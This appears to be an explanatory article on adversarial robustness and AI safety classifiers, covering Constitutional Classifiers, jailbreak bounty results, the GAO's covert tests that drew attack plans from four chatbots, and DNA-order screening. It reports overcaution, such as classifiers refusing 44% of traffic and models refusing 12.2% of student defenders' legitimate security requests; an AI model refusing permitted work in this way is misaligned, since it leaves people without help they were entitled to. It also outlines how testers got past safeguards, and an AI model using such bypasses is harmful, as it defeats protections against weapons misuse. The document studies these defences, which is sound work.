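A cleverer combination of features can't avoid the conflict either. After the attack, a positive case with a correct sturdy feature looks like an ordinary negative case with a wrong one. Ordinary cases with a wrong sturdy feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must follow the fragile features in at least four fifths of them. It will follow those features in the same proportion of the attacked cases that look identical, and there it will be wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of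 95%, or 19%. By the same argument, a classifier with 96% accuracy can have at most 76% under attack.

These limits are proved for the model case. Real data need not contain one sturdy feature and thousands of fragile ones, but something similar seems to happen. In experiments on handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly informative features, while a hardened one ignored them. Hardening could improve ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, but the benefit disappeared as they added more. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a related theoretical result that the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features in the models it studies.

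Adversarial training could remove much of a stock screen's value to an investor, because the screen's profits may come from the weak signals that this training discards. Investors also have less need for the protection, since usually nobody is altering those signals case by case.

### What hardening costs on real images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks as of July 2026. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

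| Benchmark | Permitted change to each colour value (out of 255) | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the hardened model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model. Under attack, it still fails on a quarter of the images, but ordinary models fail on nearly all of them.

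All three robust models use a method from 2024, the same year as the newest model on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on CIFAR-10, though its 74% under attack is about a point lower. The best published figure rose from 47% in 2018 to 71% in 2023, so progress appears to have slowed since.

Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design between the hardened and ordinary models. When Bunzel compared only models of identical design, hardening lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports results for one network trained on CIFAR-100 in several ways. Ordinary training took 4.9 hours and gave 78.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Standard adversarial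 training took 24.2 hours and gave 58.6% and 25.7%. A faster method with a single attack step took only 3.5 hours but lost about as much ordinary accuracy, giving 58.9% on unaltered images and 25.3% under attack.

Accuracy under attack is also an average, so it can hide weak spots. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) tested a TRADES model on CIFAR-10 that was right on 52.2% of all attacked images but only 27.7% of those in its weakest class. An attacker who can choose the class will choose that one. Attackers may also alter images in a different way, such as changing a few pixels a lot instead of all of them slightly. *Auto-ART* measures the size of a change in three ways because a test that uses only one can miss the worst failures.

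### More data

Hardened models often resist attacks much better on their training data than on new data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that resisted attacks on almost every CIFAR-10 training image. It classified 87% of new images correctly without an attack and 47% with one.

They explain how this can happen with a model case in which each input has d features and each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. The two centres are opposite each other, and each of their features is typically about 1 away from zero. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4). A simple classifier estimates the centre by averaging n labelled examples and uses the result as its weights.

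Each weight is then wrong by about σ/√n. On an ordinary new case these errors mostly cancel, and the score is about d, so a single training example can be enough for 99% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε can make the errors add up instead of cancelling. This lowers the score by about εdσ/√n. For the classifier to survive, that has to be less than d, which requires

n > ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

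leaving out constant factors. If ε stays the same, an input with 100 times as many features needs about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better in this model case, however clever it is.

The theorem does not apply to all data. In a second model case, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so it can again learn from a single example. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues needed much less data for them after adding a similar rounding step.

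For photographs, developers have made up for the shortage of real training images with synthetic ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, whereas the CIFAR-10 dataset has only 50,000 real training images. They predicted from many smaller training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This extrapolation assumes current methods, and better ones could change it. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original class. To score 100% on this test, a model would have to label some images with their original class even though people no longer see it in them.

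### Certified robustness and overlapping classes

Certified robustness is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input will alter the classifier's output, whereas a test can only show that certain attacks failed.

The proof is easy for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Any positive verdict with a higher score than that is safe. In the example with fragile features, the averaging classifier's weights add up to 1, so a permitted change of 0.06 can lower the score by 0.06. A typical score of 0.03 is therefore too low for a certificate. If the permitted change were 0.001, almost every correct verdict would qualify for one.

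A verification program can calculate the range of values that each layer of a neural network might produce and pass that range on to the next layer. The ranges tend to become too wide, so the program may fail to certify an input that is safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reports that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

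A certificate covers one input and one set of changes. If it covers changes of up to 2 in each colour value, it guarantees nothing about a change of 3 or a rotated picture. For a new input, it guarantees that the verdict is stable but not that the verdict is correct. It also doesn't help much against someone who writes a harmful request from scratch.

Zhang and Sun argue that overlap between classes limits certified accuracy. If some inputs could belong to either class, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness makes the problem worse, because the classifier must give one answer throughout a neighbourhood, and that answer is wrong somewhere if the neighbourhood contains both classes. In the bell-curve example, with both classes equally common and a shift of 1, no threshold has a robust accuracy above 84.1%. A threshold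 of zero achieves this and also gives the best ordinary accuracy, so overlap can limit robust accuracy even where there is no trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy.

Robust error provably can't be lower than the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun also calculated the limit for an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, whose distribution they knew. The best possible ordinary accuracy was 91.5%, and the limit on certified accuracy was 85.7%. A network trained for certification reached 84.2%.

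For CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution because nobody knows the true one. Their estimate puts the limit at 67.49% for changes of up to 2 in each colour value, but the best hardened model scores 75.3% under changes four times as large. Either the attacks miss many failures or the estimated limit is too low. The second seems more likely, because estimating a distribution over 3,072 numbers from tens of thousands of images is very unreliable. The 67.49% figure is therefore not a proven limit on real systems.

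### Tolerating a small share of bad changes

Robey and colleagues propose a weaker goal, probabilistic robustness, which lets a classifier fail on a small share ρ of the permitted changes. It minimises

E [ 1{ Pr over δ [ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ } ]

where h is the classifier and δ is a change drawn at random. Robey and colleagues prove that in some high-dimensional model cases, this goal costs no ordinary accuracy, unlike worst-case robustness. They also show that it requires no more data than ordinary training, and their training method takes less computing than adversarial training.

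Average accuracy is a good standard for noise, because nobody arranges the dust on a camera lens to make a classifier mistake a truck for a bird. If 1% of dust patterns cause a mistake, the operator can expect about one mistake in 100 pictures and judge whether that is acceptable.

This is a bad standard when an attacker can search. Suppose each feature in the earlier classifier, which averages 10,000 fragile features, shifts up or down by 0.06 at random. The shifts almost cancel, and the average typically moves by only 0.0006. Flipping a typical case would take a move of 0.03, or 50 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10^500. The classifier would therefore pass for almost any ρ an operator might choose. But an attacker who knows the weights can flip the case on the first attempt by shifting every feature the same way.

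Lowering ρ therefore doesn't make the probabilistic standard protect against attack. The standard could be adequate against an attacker who can only make random changes and has few attempts, but an operator would need good reason to believe that attackers are this limited.

### The case for fixing the system instead

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most firms should not spend money on making their models robust, because they can limit the damage from attacks more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

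They start from a simple comparison of costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through hardening and p the share of cases that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack c_a. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model, while the hardened one does as well on attacks as on everything else. Setting the two models' expected costs equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

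z = A·p·c_a / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

If an attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is A·p, the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of cases that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of cases, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, before counting the extra cost of training. Few of the hardened image models come close to a loss that small. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and if it costs 100 times as much, to 48 points.

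The assumption about hardened models is generous, since even the best one on CIFAR-10 fails on a quarter of attacked images. Using the actual figures for that benchmark, and assuming that the ordinary model fails under every attack, the hardened model is worth having only if attacks exceed the following share of cases:

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Attacks needed to justify hardening |
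|---|---|
| The same | 7.3% of cases |
| 100 times as much | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 10,000 times as much | About 1 in 128,000 |

Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of decisions to estimate how common attacks are. By the 3/n rule, about 40 audited cases without an attack would rule out an attack rate of 7.3%, while ruling out a rate of one in 128,000 would take about 380,000. So a firm can easily show that it doesn't need hardening if each attack would cost it little, but not if each would cost it a great deal. The audits also don't measure the risk from attackers who have yet to start.

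Other measures make attacks harder to attempt or shorten the time they work. A firm can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query the model, limit the number of attempts, add rules written by people, watch for unusual customers and retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. Logs help the firm trace an attack, and reversible decisions limit the loss.

As evidence, Raff and colleagues examine eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and faked videos to get past a Chinese government tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key, would have been a better defence than a more robust face classifier. In another, researchers copied a company's spam filter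 and used the copy to design emails that got past the original, but other parts of the company's detection system still worked.

In one case, however, Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the only viable remedies. Researchers took apart an antivirus product and found text that made its classifier treat malware as harmless. The company could not restrict access to the classifier, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

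The evidence supports checking system design first, but it is too limited to show that most firms can ignore model robustness. Eight cases are a small sample, and the paper's ratings of the likelihood of each type of attack are partly the researchers' own judgements. Public cases may be scarce because attacks are rare, or because victims don't notice or report them. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that as firms improve their other defences, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend that governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models treat robustness as a primary concern.

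### When one success cannot be undone

The strongest reply to Raff and colleagues is that many of these measures work only if there is time to correct a mistake. Suppose a bank's fraud classifier has the CIFAR-10 failure rates under attack. If the bank holds each payment for a day, a reviewer can stop nine out of ten frauds the classifier misses. The table shows the share of attacks that succeed.

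| | Payment leaves at once | Payment held for review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 10% |
| Hardened classifier | 25% | 2.5% |

The hold helps more than hardening does, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. But if the money leaves immediately for a country that won't return it, a review the next day recovers nothing, and only the left-hand column matters. Raff and colleagues note that an ordinary borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a criminal may have moved the money out of reach, so the costs of the two mistakes can differ by orders of magnitude.

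Instructions for a weapon are harder still to take back. Logging the conversation may help the police, and banning the account may prevent a second request, but the person already has the answer. Measures that act before the answer goes out, such as identity checks or holding a suspicious request for review, don't have this problem. A hardened model may not be enough by itself, because a safeguard that let through a quarter of attacks would soon fail. Where the harm from one successful attack can't be undone, the operator needs both a hardened classifier and checks that act before its decision takes effect.

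### Which remedy suits which task

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone searches for failures and whether the operator can undo them. The table gives a starting point for typical cases.

| Task | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ranking | Ordinary training and limits on position size | Hardening may discard the weak signals that make the profit |
| Reading blurred or noisy scans | Probabilistic robustness | Noise does not search for failures |
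| Factory camera with lighting that varies within known limits | Certified robustness | The permitted changes are small and well defined |
| Consumer loans | Income figures from employers, and delayed payment in suspicious cases | Checking a claim is more reliable than detecting a false one from the form |
| Spam filtering | Frequent retraining | Each miss does little harm and users report it quickly |
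| Malware detection on customers' computers | Adversarial training and frequent updates | Attackers can study the product in private |
| Account recovery | A second proof of identity, limits on attempts and a waiting period | The owner has time to object |
| Chatbot safeguard against weapons queries | Adversarial training, several layers of checks and review before the answer | Nobody can take the answer back |

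An operator who hardens a classifier should also set its threshold again. Hardening changes the classifier's scores, so a threshold that wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests before may block many more afterwards. Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy may then come from false alarms.

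## Error rates of security classifiers in use

Strict security classifiers can raise many false alarms. In 2025, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers held up well against attack but refused about 44% of traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what they should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

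### The 2025 classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) tested the prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

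A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test using attacks held back from training, the model refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. This test is weaker evidence than the 3,000 hours of human attacks, because a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defence. The human results don't apply to the later version, because the prototype was much stricter.

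The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. Further testing found attacks in which the message and the reply each looked harmless on its own. Such attacks also tend to make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

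The researchers addressed this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the question. It reads the user's message first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, and can stop the reply at any point. It used about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers looked for a more efficient way to run it.

### A cheap first stage and an expensive second one

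A classifier cascade saves computing by using a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that look suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂ and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. To save much more, the researchers needed a first stage that used less compute.

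Cunningham and colleagues built the first stage from numbers that the guarded model already computes. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a harmfulness score, which adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, average computation falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's.

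Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with the same polite question as a harmless one, and the probe shouldn't learn to treat that opening as suspicious. The researchers first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. They then give each position t in a training example the weight

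w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all positions s

where z_t is the averaged score there. A position with a score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe therefore pays almost no penalty for calling the opening of a harmful exchange harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

For the exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines the probe with a separate classifier:

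z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe puts the chance of harm at 90% and the classifier puts it at 10%, the combined estimate is about 55%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The measured gain may be slightly too large, since the researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure it, but equal weights did nearly as well.

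A two-stage cascade reduces false alarms but increases misses, because it refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. The first stage alone would stop 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 exchanges in 10 million. The second stage refuses only about one in 110 of those, which leaves 5,000 refusals. An attack succeeds if either stage misses it, so if the first stage missed 1% of attacks and the second missed 2% of the rest, the system would miss about 3%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is practical because its false alarms use only a little computing.

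### Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The first is Anthropic's reconstruction of the 2025 design, and the last is the cascade with the probe. The table adds a 95% interval for each vulnerability rate, calculated from the counts.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
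|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability here is a reusable method for getting past the classifier. Testers had eight questions about weapons, and a method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. The rate therefore measures how often people find such a method, not the share of attacks that succeed. Once someone has found one, most further attempts with it may work until Anthropic blocks it.

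Four of the 13 methods found against the 2025 design worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that finding them took an average of 27 hours. One method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty programme found such a method for either cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find one therefore partly reflected who took part and what tools they had.

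### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can establish

The last row of the table looks like a large improvement, since 0.0051 is little more than a quarter of 0.0187. But it rests on one discovery. If attempts are independent, the number of vulnerabilities found follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. With an expected number m, the chance of finding one or none is

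e^(−m) × (1 + m)

The chance of finding at most one vulnerability falls to 2.5% when the expected number, m, is 5.57. This sets the upper end of the interval at 5.57 vulnerabilities per 198,000 attempts, or 0.028 per thousand. The lower end is m = 0.025, or about 0.0001 per thousand, where the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%. The interval includes the 2025 design's rate of 0.0187 per thousand, so the count alone does not establish that the new system is harder to break.

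The 2025 design's rate is also uncertain, so a direct comparison is fairer. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities across the two systems, and the new system received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the new system. Most researchers would not consider that good evidence of a difference.

The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the chance of so few would be about 4.5% if they were no better than the 2025 design. All three judge replies in context, so this is some evidence that doing so helps. But for the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the tests by replacing half the questions, giving testers sample questions with marking schemes and shifting the rewards towards universal methods. The four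 systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

The true uncertainty is probably greater than these calculations suggest, because attempts aren't independent. A tester may send thousands of messages while refining one idea, so the 198,000 attempts contain far fewer separate chances of a discovery.

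Counting hours avoids part of this problem. Testers made one discovery in about 1,736 hours on the new system. The same calculation puts the average time per discovery between about 310 and 69,000 hours. At the lower end, 40 people as skilled as these testers would find a serious vulnerability in one working day. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one discovery took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery for any of the other systems. That comparison favours whichever system has the fewest discoveries, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery.

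The saving in computation is much better established. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, a system using 3.5% as much as that design would add less than 1%. This figure is rough because the reconstruction in the table isn't identical to the system Sharma and colleagues measured, but a developer whose classifier uses so little computation has little reason not to check every exchange.

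### 5,000 refusals in 10 million queries

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in every 10 million queries, compared with 4.4 million at a rate of 44%. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate by running the classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. The rate includes all refusals, whether or not the request was harmful, but most are probably false alarms because attacks are rare.

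Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In their own table, however, Anthropic's reconstruction of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of queries, so the rate fell by about a third. The final system uses less computation than the two intermediate systems but refused perhaps 1,200 to 1,400 more queries per 10 million, although these figures come from different periods of traffic.

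Someone who sent 20 queries a day would have about a 26% chance of at least one refusal in a month if refusals were random, but they probably aren't. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists are probably refused more often than other users.

### When defenders get the refusals

There is good evidence of this concentration in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same information. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 requests to language models from an American college competition, in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, and the models refused 12.2% of them, or about 290.

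| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Students who explained that they were authorised were refused more often, perhaps because the explanation made the task sound more dangerous. A bare claim of authorisation is weak evidence, since an attacker can make it too. Campbell proposes that operators verify authorisation separately and pass the result to the system as its own signal, so that the system does not have to rely on the user's claim.

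The study shows that an average over all users can hide serious harm to the people whose work a security classifier is supposed to protect. A team that can't get help hardening its systems may end up less secure, while attackers can turn to tools with no such limits. But the study measured refusals by the models in general, so its 12.2% is not the error rate of a particular safeguard classifier. It included no attackers, so it can't show how many harmful requests the same caution stopped. It also didn't measure how much time the students lost or how many rephrased the question.

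### Wider safety margins in 2026

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. The model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train other models on its outputs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic says that it blocks a wider "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which in the terms used here means that it lowered the threshold.

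Rates per session and per query are not directly comparable. If a session contained 20 queries and blocks fell at random, the earlier rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of sessions, while a rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. The consequences also differ, because a less capable Claude model answers when Fable 5's classifiers trigger. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which justifies a lower threshold than an outright refusal would.

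Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, such testers would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, gives results from outside testers hired to attack its cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without obtaining a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 100 questions that could have either a harmful or a legitimate purpose, and on none of 100 harmful questions. With no successes in 100, the true success rate for harmful questions could still be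 as high as 3%.

Whether the 11 possible failures reported by Trajectory Labs count as errors depends on how an error is defined. Anthropic judged one to be permitted defensive work. In the other ten, it found that Fable 5.1 had answered only requests that its rules allow. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. By Anthropic's standard, the classifier made no mistake in any of them. That distinction might matter little to a software company attacked with such an exploit, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided.

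After a researcher said they had broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to Kovacs, an editor at the news site SecurityWeek. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak's score on the first criterion can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew of it, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it.

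Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 had fewer than Fable 5 at launch, though more than the less capable Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, and if users were making similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. A few days of traffic would be enough to confirm the drop in blocks, but confirming that robustness hasn't fallen would take another long round of attacks.

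### The US government's covert tests

Most of these results come from the company that sells the models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, became public on 18 November 2026. In the tests, held in the spring, investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty explosive and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. They obtained usable information from all four, in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

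All four chatbot platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that prompts the investigators had prepared from published sources failed on all four, and that the investigators succeeded only after adapting to the answers they received. A test that ended with the prepared prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score.

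Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. The GAO judged the conversation as a whole and concluded that it had given an attacker usable help. Both judgments can be right, because a few bad answers may be enough for an attacker, and answers that are acceptable separately may be harmful together. The share of attackers who end up with a workable plan is a better measure of this kind of safeguard than the share of bad replies.

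Investigators consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans. The experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. But one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls around its targets, as WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* notes. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so the result did not come from the chatbots alone.

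Four tests are too few to rank the platforms, and the GAO agreed with Anthropic that they lack statistical significance. They still provide some evidence about how often such investigators can break a typical chatbot. If the rate were below 47%, the chance of four successes in four tests would be below 5%. The results provide little evidence about the Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic trained those to recognise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the GAO asked about explosives and the power grid. Google said that the tests used earlier versions of its models, and the other companies said they were still improving theirs, so the tests would have to be repeated to show whether the newer models do better.

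### Face verification and DNA orders

Face verification checks whether two pictures show the same person. Operators usually cap the more dangerous error first by choosing a false-match rate, the share of impostors the system will accept. They then measure and try to minimise the share of genuine users it rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares algorithms this way. At one false match per million comparisons, for example, the best algorithms reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs of good-quality photographs. NIST's current guidelines for logging in to government services allow at most one false match in 10,000.

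Those rates are averages from comparing pictures of different people who are making no effort to look alike, so they don't measure how often a mask or a faked video would succeed. Operators have to test for those attacks separately. The average can also hide differences between groups. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms had false-match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some demographic groups than for others. A threshold that lets in one impostor in 10,000 overall could let in one in 1,000 for some groups.

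Companies that make DNA to order screen for sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Their software compares each order with a database, and a match normally goes to a specialist, who examines the sequence and checks who the customer is. As in Anthropic's cascade, the first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't make the final decision. The specialist also has information that a chatbot's classifier usually lacks, such as the customer's name, employer and delivery address.

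This screening also faces inputs that its designers did not foresee. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After the suppliers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions that the researchers considered most likely to work. The researchers generated these versions on a computer and did not make the toxins, so nobody has confirmed that the 3% still missed are dangerous.
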